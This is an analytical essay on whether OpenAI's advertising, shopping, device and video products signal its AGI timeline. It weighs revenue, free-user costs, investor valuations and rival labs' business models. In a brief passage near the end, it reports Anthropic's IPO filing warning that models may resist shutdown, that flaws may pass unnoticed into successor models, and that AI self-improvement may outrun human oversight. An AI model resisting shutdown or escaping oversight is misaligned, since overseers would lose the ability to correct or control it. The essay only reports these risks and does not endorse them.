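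OpenAI can use its forecast of 2030 revenue to win deals now, though. Stan notes that OpenAI prepared the July presentation for a computing deal. A partner who builds a data center today because OpenAI forecasts $350 billion of revenue in 2030 is in effect lending against future sales, and ads are probably a large part of those sales. Even a very impatient lab therefore has a reason to start an ad business and show that it grows. OpenAI's leaders don't need to believe that people will still click on ads in 2030, as long as the partner does.

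Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI can raise money faster by selling to businesses. Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. That increase is worth $13 billion a year, thirteen times the yearly rate of its ad business in August. Brockman said that most of the revenue now comes from business customers, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). A lab that only wanted money for compute would put its next engineer on coding agents. But ads take little away from that work, because they earn money from people who would never have bought a coding agent.

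The device does much worse on this test than the ads. The Decoder reports that in the February documents, OpenAI expected hardware and "new products" to bring in $100 million in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027 and $15 billion in 2030. The 2027 figure is about 2% of that year's training budget, before subtracting the cost of making the devices. If OpenAI does expect AGI soon, there must be some other explanation for the device.

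### What free users cost

ChatGPT's free users cost OpenAI money whether or not it shows them ads. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in November 2026 its roughly 100 million paying customers were 8.5% of weekly users, so almost 1.1 billion people paid nothing. The paying share has been growing. Early in the year, OpenAI had about 59 million subscribers and business users out of more than 900 million, or between 6% and 7%.

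OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends on its other products, and its audited accounts don't show it either. According to figures from those accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. It spent $7.5 billion on the direct costs of earning that revenue, $19.18 billion on research and development, and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing.

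The best estimate of OpenAI's spending on free users comes from the research organization Epoch AI. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) cite a report in The Information that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. They infer that the rest, around $4 billion, went on free users. The total is more than the $7.5 billion in OpenAI's accounts for the direct cost of revenue, so OpenAI must record some of its inference spending elsewhere. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that it counts at least part of the spending on free users as marketing, because the free version is the main way OpenAI advertises ChatGPT.

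Four billion dollars divided among the about 850 million people using ChatGPT for free at the end of 2025 is a little under $5 each. The true average was higher, because there were fewer free users earlier in the year. Burch (2026), in *Artificial Influence*, arrives at $17 a year by dividing OpenAI's net loss for half of 2025 among its users. But that loss included research, and Sevilla and colleagues note that about half of it reportedly came from an accounting adjustment to investors' rights. So $17 is much too high an estimate of the cost of answering people's questions.

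For 2026, if free users took 45% of the projected $14.1 billion for inference, they cost $6.3 billion, or about $6 each. The number of ads needed to earn that back depends heavily on the price:

- At $60 per thousand views, ChatGPT's launch price, a user would have to see 100 ads a year.
- At $14.29, which Burch gives as Google's average, it would take about 420, or just over one a day.
- At $6.70, her figure for Instagram, it would take about 900, or two to three a day.

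These are all small numbers of ads by internet standards. But in August fewer than half of eligible US users saw any ads, and advertisers pay much less to reach people in poor countries, where many free users live. A small number of heavy users also cost far more than $6. Burch's own calculation ranges from a handful of ads a day for a user who costs little to serve to more than anyone would put up with for an expensive one.

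At the August rate, ads covered about a sixth of what free users cost. The $11 billion in ad revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2027 would cover the full cost even if it rose by three-quarters. Sevilla and colleagues, writing just as the tests began, thought ads could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. By their estimate, too, ads might or might not pay for the free tier, and they would not leave much for research in the next few years.

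A dollar of ad revenue leaves OpenAI with more money than a dollar from a paying user. In 2025 it spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and took in about $13.1 billion, so each dollar from customers left about 66 cents after the cost of serving them. OpenAI already bears the cost of serving free users, so it keeps most of each dollar that advertisers pay to reach them. This is presumably why it told investors that ads would improve its margins. $1 billion of ads is therefore worth about $1.5 billion of other sales, which is still small compared with what OpenAI spends on compute.

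Ad revenue is equally useful for offsetting monthly bills whether a lab expects AGI in two years or twenty. Of the explanations for ads, this one depends least on the lab's timeline.

A critic can ask why a lab in a hurry to build AGI would keep its free users at all. Four billion dollars was about a fifth of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, and the chips that serve free users could run experiments instead. OpenAI could also move free users to a small, old model and give the saved compute to its researchers.

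OpenAI instead chose to offer free users more. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in March 2025 in Ben Thompson's technology and business newsletter Stratechery, Altman said DeepSeek had changed his thinking about what free users should get, and that they would get GPT-5. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had just become famous by giving everyone a very good model that showed its reasoning as it worked. So the cost of the free tier is partly OpenAI's choice, and competition has pushed the company to spend more on it.

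Some of that money comes back through subscriptions. If all of the roughly 41 million customers who began paying in 2026 pay $8 a month, the price of the cheapest US plan, they bring in about $3.9 billion a year, almost four times the August rate for ads. The true figure could be lower because prices vary by country, or higher because many people choose a more expensive plan. Either way, OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep the free version good. But that reason fits a long timeline at least as well as a short one, and a lab that thinks AGI is close would want more from a billion people than the chance to sell them subscriptions.

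### Do the products teach the models anything?

Users might help a lab build AGI, because their conversations show it what people want an AI to do and where it fails. For example, Altman told Thompson that when OpenAI first sold access to GPT-3, the only real business anyone built on it was writing advertising copy. But developers kept using OpenAI's testing page to chat with the model about whatever they liked, and this helped persuade the company to build a chatbot, though many people inside OpenAI expected ChatGPT to flop.

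People who use a product can therefore show a lab things its researchers missed, but only if the lab is allowed to learn from them. In 2025, OpenAI's policies let it train on conversations from free and personal accounts unless the user opted out, but it did not train on business customers' data by default. When it launched its Atlas browser, it said it would train on the web pages people visited only if they opted in. So the chatbot gave OpenAI far more to learn from than the browser did. Ads add hardly anything, because knowing which hiking boots people click on does little to make a model more capable.

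CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI*, a very short post, argues that OpenAI wants to build a world simulator, a model that can predict how scenes in the physical world will unfold. On this view, Sora was to video what ChatGPT is to text, and its users' likes, views and comments would help OpenAI improve the model. An AI that could simulate the world well might also learn to act in it, which would be useful for robots.

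That is a reasonable hope for video models, but it does little to justify a video app. People like clips because they are funny or strange, and a clip might do well because it shows something that could never happen, such as a cat outwrestling a historical figure. Likes are therefore a poor guide for a simulator, which has to learn what would really happen.

The app was also an expensive way to get feedback. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that people made about 330 million videos with it in 2025. They take the price OpenAI charged outside developers, ten cents a second, assume clips of ten seconds, and subtract a guess at OpenAI's profit. The compute comes to roughly $250 million, or about 75 cents a clip. (That is nearly $3 million a day, closer to the Journal's figure for Sora's losses than to Forbes's.)

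OpenAI could instead have generated a million clips and paid people $15 an hour to spend three minutes on each, noting every error in the physics. The clips would have cost about $750,000, and so would the labor. For less than 1% of what the app cost, OpenAI would have had feedback on the physics, which a simulator needs to get right. It would have lost the variety of what millions of people think to ask for. That variety has some value, but it is hard to believe it is worth $248 million.

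OpenAI's choices when it closed the Sora app also count against the idea that it launched the app mainly as a step toward AGI. It kept the simulation research going, so it must have thought the research didn't need the app. It also canceled training runs for new video models, which suggests that it had come to see even the research as less urgent than coding agents.

The case for agents that use a browser is stronger. An AI that can do most office work has to be able to navigate websites, and anyone can check whether it succeeded in returning a jacket by seeing whether the refund arrives. That is a much clearer signal than a like, so shopping is better training for an AI than video. This gives OpenAI a reason to care about dots and the Wallet beyond any fee.

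But labs can also get most of this without consumers. They pay suppliers to build the practice environments that Patel described, where a model can attempt ten thousand jacket returns in an afternoon and a program checks each one, without involving real shops or shoppers. Real customers become more useful later, when the agent works and the lab needs to find the odd cases that nobody thought to simulate.

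### A billion users or the best model

In March 2025 Thompson asked Altman whether a website with a billion daily users that didn't have to pay to attract them or the most advanced AI model would be more valuable in five years. Altman answered, "The 1-billion user site I think."

He explained this by comparing AGI to the transistor, the tiny switch inside every computer chip. AGI would be plentiful and cheap and would spread into everything, so by itself it would "not be a differentiator". He expected most models, except the most advanced, to become interchangeable quickly. He thought lasting advantages would come from having a giant consumer internet company, the cheapest means of running AI (chips, data centers and energy), and the best research.

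His description of the consumer company covers much of what OpenAI went on to do. He wanted three or four services on the scale of ChatGPT, sold as one subscription, and a login that would let people use their own AI, with its years of memory about them, on other companies' sites. He also mentioned new kinds of devices and web browsers. He suggested a fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's research tool, as long as nobody could pay for better placement.

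Newport and Griffin both connected OpenAI's consumer products with the disappointing reception of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, but Altman had described the browser, the devices and the purchase fee about five months before GPT-5 came out, so those can't have been a reaction to it. He had not mentioned Sora's feed, and he was unenthusiastic about advertising. He told Thompson he was more excited about charging a lot for "a really great automated software engineer" than about making dimes from ads, and that other ways to make money were higher on his list. The critics could therefore still be right that ads and the video app reflect a change of heart.

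If Altman's comparison is right, the critics' argument fails at its first premise, that AGI would make any advertising business trivial. It might do so for the world as a whole and not for the company that builds it. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Several labs will build AGI at about the same time, and it will be cheap to run.
2. Competition will then stop any of them from charging much for AGI itself.
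3. The profit will go to whoever already has the customers.
4. A lab that expects AGI soon should therefore collect customers now.

On this view, a lab that expects AGI soon has reason to hurry into consumer products, including a device that people might keep by their bed for years. This is also the best available explanation of why such a lab would pay to serve a billion free users, with ads helping to cover the bill. It is much better than the argument from data because it holds even if the products do nothing for research.

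The third step is the weak point in this reasoning. An AGI that can do most paid work can build apps, so a rival could copy ChatGPT, its browser and its shopping assistant very quickly. Only habit, trust and the memory of past conversations would be hard to copy. Altman is betting heavily on memory, the AI that has "gotten to know you over your life". That could be an advantage, though a user's own AGI might be good at moving those memories to a competitor.

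People also leave for better models more readily than the comparison with the transistor suggests. DeepSeek drew enormous numbers of users in early 2025 with a free model that was better than the one they were used to. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken its underlying model within three. In December 2025 Altman stopped all work on ads so that his staff could improve ChatGPT. He would have had little reason to do that if a site with a billion users were worth more than the best model, however good the site's own model was.

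OpenAI's budget also suggests that Altman expects users, for the rest of the decade, to stay only as long as its model is among the best. In February 2026 the company planned to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030, which would be odd if models were about to become as interchangeable as transistors.

Altman's answer to Thompson is awkward in another way, because he was picturing 2030 and still imagined people buying subscriptions, signing in to websites and choosing between gadgets. Asked how AI would affect jobs, he said his instinct was that it "seeps through the economy", eating things little by little and then faster. That could be true of an AGI that arrives in 2027 and spreads slowly, as Amodei thinks possible. It is harder to reconcile with a machine that does most economically valuable work by 2028. In the same conversation, Altman said the term AGI had become "almost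 completely devalued". For a critic who argues that he expects a gentler future than his more dramatic speeches suggest, this interview is better evidence than the ads.

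## Whose expectations do the products reveal?

Altman told Thompson what he himself expected, but he neither funds nor builds OpenAI's consumer products. Investors put up much of the money, and OpenAI hired people from consumer companies to run the work. An ad in ChatGPT may therefore reflect what investors like, or what a former head of Facebook knows how to make, and show very little about when Altman expects AGI.

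### Are the ads for investors?

Popst argued that investors believe in revenue from ads and shopping more readily than in what a superintelligence might earn, so a lab may want such products whatever its leaders think about AGI. Most investors know how Google and Meta make money from nonpaying users, and OpenAI has about a billion of them. Journalists have applied the argument to OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO).

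OpenAI filed for its IPO in June 2026. It was then aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion and a debut as early as September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026). By September, Altman had said the IPO would not happen that year, and Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts it in the first half of 2027.

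When OpenAI took ads to 89 countries in October, CNA described the expansion as a way to boost revenue ahead of the possible IPO. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026), going public would in turn put pressure on OpenAI to keep making more money from its ad system while it works toward AGI.

Axios went furthest, in March, when it called the ad tests a move "designed to impress potential investors, not the consumer". The same article says the closure of Sora and the turn toward business customers were also meant to impress investors. Both explanations could be right, since Sora lost money and ads should make money. But a motive that explains starting one consumer product and closing another equally well is hard to disprove, and Axios quotes no investor who confirms it.

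If ads had changed how investors value OpenAI, we would expect investors to have paid more for each dollar of expected revenue after ads launched. The table compares funding rounds from before and after the launch.

| Round | Valuation | Revenue used for comparison | Price per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | $11.6 billion forecast for 2025 | about $14 |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $105 billion forecast for 2027 | about $12 |
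| March 2025 | $300 billion | $13.1 billion earned in 2025 | about $23 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $35 billion forecast for 2026 | about $24 |

The 2024 figures come from Fortune (2024). The autumn prices look lower because they are set against the following year's revenue, so autumn should be compared with autumn and March with March. On either comparison, the price per dollar of revenue hardly changed. We can't observe whether investors would have paid less without the prospect of ads. But OpenAI was forecasting roughly a tripling of revenue in 2024 and again in 2026, so slower growth doesn't seem to have hidden a gain in price from ads.

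Ads could explain a small or large part of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, depending on whether investors look at current revenue or the 2030 forecast. In the autumn, ads brought in about 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and 2% of the valuation is $25 billion. OpenAI forecasts that ads will bring in $100 billion of its $350 billion revenue in 2030. An investor who believed that forecast and valued every dollar of 2030 revenue equally would attribute about $360 billion of the valuation to ads. Ads therefore explain much of the valuation only if investors believe the forecast, which Emarketer's analysts strongly doubted.

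### The autumn funding round

OpenAI tried to raise money privately in the same months that its ad business was spreading fastest, which gives a rough test of whether ads impress investors. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The company later sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

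In October, OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). On November 6, investors wired the first $11 billion of a new funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, citing Bloomberg). By December 1, OpenAI had cut its target for the round to $20 billion, given investors more time, and still not closed it. The valuation was 47% above March's, so this was hardly a collapse, but OpenAI's earlier rounds had usually raised more than their targets.

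The investors' complaints were about valuation and spending. Ads do not come up in finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie als Massstab* (2026), which summarizes the Financial Times report in German. According to that summary, one person who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the two should not be priced within 20% of each other. Anthropic had just listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and it had lost $567 million in its latest quarter, against roughly $11 billion at OpenAI. Other investors worried about whether spending on AI would pay off at all.

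A familiar business should reassure wealthy individuals more than most people. In March, OpenAI raised more than $3 billion from individual investors through banks. In the autumn, when ChatGPT had far more advertisers than in March, an adviser to wealthy clients told the Financial Times that none of them was interested, a first for him with an AI lab's funding round.

The biggest backers had reasons to invest that depend on neither ads nor AGI. Amazon and Nvidia, which anchored the March round along with SoftBank, sell OpenAI the computing it spends its money on. Amazon announced its investment in late February, when the ad test was less than three weeks old, so it can't have been responding to the test's results. It may have liked the plan to sell ads.

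New Street Research has forecast a huge ad business for OpenAI, but that doesn't show that investors would pay more for its shares. The claim that the ads are meant to impress investors therefore depends mostly on how journalists interpret OpenAI's motives. They may well be right, but there is little sign that the ads have impressed investors.

### Or is the AGI talk for investors?

Skeptics make the opposite claim at least as often. They think that talk of imminent AGI raises the money, and that the ads show what the business really is. Griffin's phrase "a plea for funding" summarizes this view, and Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a scholarly argument for it in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*.

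He distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which rises fast and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype promises to transform civilization at some undefined point in the future. Because nobody can check that promise now, investors can stay excited for much longer. Different investors can also attach different hopes to a technology that might do anything, and its promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. Makers of a narrowly defined product such as insulin find it harder to recover from failure. He argues that venture capital supports deep hype because its investors look for companies with no profits yet but enormous possible growth.

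His paper is theoretical and based on AI leaders' statements and documents. It explains well how AGI talk could attract money, but it doesn't measure whether investors paid more because of it. The theory also fits very short timelines poorly. People can check a promise of "AGI within two years", so a promoter who wanted to avoid that would choose a later date. But a promoter could also loosen the definition of AGI, as OpenAI's leaders have done.

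OpenAI's funding announcements are some evidence against the idea that it still needs the promise of AGI to raise money. In March 2025 it announced its $40 billion round under the headline *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). When OpenAI (2026) announced its $122 billion round a year later, at nearly three times the valuation, it didn't use the term AGI. It wrote about $2 billion of revenue a month, 900 million weekly users and growing sales to businesses, and mentioned its ad pilot in half a sentence.

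Even so, the 2026 announcement was ambitious, since OpenAI compared itself to the builders of electricity, highways and the internet. It also wrote that as models improve, "the limiting factor shifts from intelligence to usability". This is close to what Altman told Thompson about models becoming interchangeable, and it is a reason to build products even if the technology hasn't stalled. OpenAI may still talk about AGI to investors in private.

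### What would separate the two claims

Both claims imply that OpenAI is telling investors something its leaders don't fully believe, and they differ on which part. Share prices might have helped settle the question if news about ads and news about AGI had arrived at different times. But OpenAI announced its $1 billion ad run rate on August 31 and released GPT-6 Astra, with Brockman's talk of AGI, days later, so investors who made offers in mid-September had heard both.

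OpenAI's presentation to investors on November 10 is a better clue. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by PYMNTS, the results of the ad business were unclear. A company that ran ads mainly to impress investors would presumably have shown them good numbers ten weeks after announcing the $1 billion. Either the numbers had disappointed or OpenAI thought other things mattered more. Brockman had spent the previous week talking about business customers. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that Brockman also said potential business customers had doubted OpenAI was serious about them a year earlier, when it was still focused on consumers. So the consumer products may even have made it harder for OpenAI to win business customers, the part of its business that investors care about most.

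The S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, would be much better evidence. A company has to describe its risks there, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. If OpenAI's leaders expect AGI by 2029, the document ought to warn that AGI could disrupt the markets the company's ads depend on, or explain why it won't. If the AGI talk is mostly for show, it should shrink to a line or two once lawyers have checked the document. OpenAI filed its first version confidentially, so outsiders can't read it yet.

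OpenAI's plan to borrow more may also give it a growing reason to sell ads, regardless of when it expects AGI. Shareholders can profit from a small chance of AGI because it might make their shares worth ten times as much, but lenders get the same interest whether or not AGI arrives and mainly want to know that OpenAI can keep paying. Exame notes that OpenAI has no credit rating from the main agencies, which can make its loans more expensive. Steady ad revenue should appeal to lenders more than to shareholders.

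### The people who build the products

Altman announced in May 2025 that Fidji Simo would join OpenAI as CEO of Applications. She had run Instacart, a grocery delivery company, and before that headed Facebook at Meta, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles*. Her job was separate from research and covered the consumer products that critics point to. Benji Shomair, who joined that December to work on ads, had also worked at Meta.

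People with that background will tend to build what they know. If OpenAI had put former teachers in charge of products for the same billion users, it might have ended up selling courses. Product managers can also do their jobs well without any opinion about AGI, and those who have one may disagree with the researchers. A new ad format in ChatGPT is therefore probably weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers expect.

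But the strategy can't be attributed to product staff alone, because Altman chose them. He announced Simo's hiring two months after telling Thompson that a site with a billion users would be worth more than the best model. He also stopped the ad team's work in December 2025, so when it resumed, he had at least chosen to allow it.

By the summer of 2026 Simo's title had changed to CEO of AGI deployment, so the person responsible for ads and shopping was now also officially responsible for bringing AGI to the public. The new title may mean that OpenAI sees these products as the way AGI will reach people, as its ad executives like to say, or it may just be a grander name for the same job.

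Simo left her full-time role in July because of a chronic illness, and OpenAI divided her duties among Brockman, finance chief Sarah Friar and strategy chief Jason Kwon. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reports that Brockman got the ChatGPT product business. This weakens the idea that the consumer products reflect the habits of people from Meta, because OpenAI launched dots and the Wallet, and took ads to dozens more countries, after Brockman, one of its founders, had taken charge of ChatGPT.

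Brockman also said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. If he was sincere, a person can believe AGI has been reached and still run a shopping assistant. A critic can answer that this only shows how weak his definition of AGI is.

Critics sometimes treat departures as a sign of what insiders think, but that depends on why each person left. Simo's illness has nothing to do with AGI, and OpenAI's chief marketing officer left around the same time to recover from cancer. Even a researcher who resigned in protest against ads might have been worried, like Hassabis, about users' trust rather than timelines.

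### Spending as a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organization RAND, treats company spending, which it calls the "market weight signal", as one of several ways to forecast AGI. Big technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, which the researchers regard as an implicit forecast by people who will lose money if they are wrong. In the AI boom of the 1980s, even the most ambitious project received only about $500 million over a decade.

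They give three reasons to be careful with this signal:

- The firms that invest the most often make the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm what they say.
- A firm may invest because it would be catastrophic for a rival to get there first, even if it doubts that AGI is near.
- A few very rich firms hold most of the capital and have few other investments that look as good, so they might spend a great deal without much conviction.

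(Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under the direction of RAND's researchers. That is a little awkward in a chapter about how far to trust those companies' signals, but the cautions are sensible.)

The first caution matters less for a critic who reads OpenAI's ads as a forecast. Selling ads seems to conflict with what OpenAI's leaders say about AGI, so the critic isn't counting the same opinion twice. But if OpenAI sells ads because investors like them, the ads reflect the investors' opinion, and the reasoning is circular in a different way.

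Fear of a rival clearly applies to consumer products, since OpenAI does not want to leave a billion people to Google. That fear should be weaker than in the race for AGI, because a company can survive losing some shoppers. But it would be just as strong for someone who agrees with Altman that the users are worth more than the model.

The third caution hardly applies to OpenAI. Google and Meta earn large profits and have to put them somewhere, but OpenAI spends more than it earns, and it closed Sora partly because it needed the chips elsewhere. Engineers it assigns to a smart speaker can't work on something else, so a dollar OpenAI spends on products should be better evidence of its expectations than a dollar Meta spends on another data center is of Meta's.

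But OpenAI spends far more on training models than on these products. Anyone who infers the company's expectations from its ad team has to count all its spending, and most of that is a bet that better models will be worth a great deal. The training budget doesn't show when OpenAI expects AGI either, because a company that expected twenty years of steady improvement might also spend heavily now.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three events that people often call by the same name. An AI with human-level abilities might first exist inside a lab, then spread into products, and only later change the economy. They note that productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across American manufacturing after factories adopted electricity. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

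OpenAI's ad forecast for 2030 concerns the last of these events, so its leaders or investors could believe the forecast and still expect a lab to have AGI in 2028, if they also expect the economy to take years to absorb it. Sarma and colleagues warn against counting on such a long delay, because software spreads much faster than factory wiring did and a capable enough AI could help deploy itself.

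## Do the labs with the shortest stated timelines diversify the least?

If companies that expect AGI soon have little use for side businesses, the labs with the shortest timelines should have the fewest. Comparing labs tests this more fairly than studying OpenAI alone, because its rivals hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same chips. The table covers six labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Safe Superintelligence, a small company that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded in 2024.

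| Lab | Leaders' stated timeline | Ads | Shopping | Devices | Consumer apps | Main revenue | Does a parent pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI already here, in Brockman's view (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | In development | ChatGPT | Business customers | No |
| Anthropic | About 50/50 within one to three years (February 2026) | No | Help with finding products | None announced | Claude | Business customers | No |
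| Google DeepMind | Five to ten years (January 2026) | In Google's search, not in Gemini | Yes | Phones, speakers, glasses | Gemini | Google's ads | Yes |
| Meta | Superintelligence "in sight", no date (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Smart glasses | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Ads | Yes |
| xAI | Smarter than any person by 2026 or 2027 (January 2026) | On X | Little | None of its own | Grok, X | Probably renting out chips | Yes, SpaceX |
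| Safe Superintelligence | Five to twenty years (November 2025) | No | No | No | None | None | No |

The table shows no clear pattern. Musk has one of the shortest timelines, and his company sells ads. Sutskever had nothing on sale when he gave his timeline, which is among the longest. The comparison that fits the critics' argument is between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The dates also refer to different things. Hassabis sets a much higher bar for AGI than Brockman, and Anthropic's leaders tend to talk about what AI will do inside a lab. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If all six labs used one definition, their order might change.

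### Why Anthropic doesn't sell ads

Anthropic is the critics' best example because Amodei's timeline is short and the company has no ads. In February 2026 it pledged to keep ads out of Claude. It also ran a Super Bowl campaign mocking OpenAI for bringing ads to ChatGPT, as Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* recounts. The game was on February 8, the day before OpenAI began testing ads.

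Anthropic repeated its reasons in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It worries that once a company has ad revenue targets, the pressure to keep people engaged will start to shape the product, so it has "chosen not to introduce that pressure" into Claude. Altman made much the same objection at Harvard in 2024, and it has nothing to do with timelines in either case.

Anthropic's pledge also cost it little, because it earns its money elsewhere. Usage fees, which depend on how much work Claude does for a customer, brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports 11,900 customers above $100,000. It also reports that people who use the business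 version for work other than coding bring in an average of a little under $75 a month each, or nearly $900 a year. At the August rate, ChatGPT's ads earned OpenAI about one dollar a year for each free user.

Claude's audience is small too. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini (MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). OpenAI reported in August that ads on ChatGPT were earning $1 billion a year. At the same revenue per user, ads on Claude would earn about $150 million a year. That would add roughly 0.2% to Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year. Even the $25 billion that OpenAI forecasts for 2028 would scale down to less than $4 billion for Claude, about three weeks of Anthropic's current revenue.

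If the ads made a few business customers trust Claude less, Anthropic could easily lose more than $150 million. Alex Tait, a marketing consultant, made a similar point to Digiday about how much impartiality matters to companies.

Nor does Anthropic have a large free tier to pay for. It warned investors that "free and promotional users may never convert to paid plans", and analysts found that it records the cost of serving them under sales and marketing. The filing's figures limit how large that cost can be:

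1. Sales and marketing came to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026.
2. Fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they were at least that much.
3. Marketing and advertising rose by $273 million, so they were at least that much.
4. At most about $200 million is left for free users and everything else, including the sales staff.

If the analysts are right about where Anthropic records the cost of free users, that cost was at most about 1% of its revenue. The estimate for OpenAI in 2026 was $6.3 billion, or 18% of revenue.

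With these customers, Anthropic would probably have refused ads whatever its leaders thought about AGI. On the milder figures used earlier, a lab's refusal of ads should raise the chance that it expects AGI soon from 30% to 46%, but those figures were for a company with a billion users who don't pay. If, among labs with customers like Anthropic's, 90% of those that expect AGI soon would refuse ads and 85% of the others would too, a refusal would raise the chance from 30% to only 31%.

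Anthropic buys ads, spending $33 million on them in 2024 and $147 million in 2025, and has kept increasing the budget since. Buying ads that bring in customers this year can make sense for a lab with a short timeline, just as selling ads can, because both pay off quickly.

### Will the pledge last?

Most of the people Digiday interviewed expect Anthropic to accept advertising eventually. Netflix also dismissed advertising for years, then introduced a cheaper tier with ads in 2022 after it lost subscribers and its share price fell. Anthropic's pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, but in the same post it promised more features to help people find, compare and buy products. Shirley Marschall, an expert on advertising technology, thinks that once AI agents recommend products, retailers will pay to be included, and she doubts Anthropic will turn that money down.

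Anthropic's founders can keep Claude free of ads for as long as they want, though, even if other shareholders object. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions through a single special share. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board, and as a public benefit corporation Anthropic must weigh its mission and the people it affects against shareholders' returns.

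If Anthropic does change its mind about ads, the reason will matter more than the ads themselves. Claude might by then have several hundred million free users, which would give the company the motive OpenAI has now, even if Amodei's timeline had not changed.

### What Anthropic told investors about AGI

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, amended it on November 2 and 10, and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It sold the shares at $83, and they closed the first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

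So a lab can impress investors without selling ads, at least if businesses buy its models as fast as they bought Anthropic's. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier, sponsored answers or audience products in the filing. He adds that Google and Amazon, two of the world's largest sellers of advertising, own stakes in Anthropic and supply much of its computing. Advertising has therefore helped pay for Anthropic's growth through its shareholders.

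OpenAI's S-1 is still confidential, but Anthropic's filing shows how much a company can say about imminent AGI in a legally vetted document. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing closely on his blog thezvi, concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. The filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger and trying to sound as normal as possible.

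Other readers paid more attention to the warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the risks that models will resist being shut down, that flaws in one model will pass unnoticed into the next, and that new models will arrive faster than Anthropic can test them. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

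The risk warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, because a company can get into trouble for leaving out a risk but rarely for including one. The business plan is better evidence, because investors who relied on it when buying shares could sue if Anthropic never meant to pursue it.

Anthropic didn't give investors a date for AGI, as far as press accounts show. In an amended filing, it said it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply faster progress driven by AI, although none of its current models had passed it. It also said it did not expect to be able to let Claude build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight (UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report). In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a timeline of how the company has used AI in its research, the last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated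 "20XX?", though Clark is more definite when he speaks for himself.

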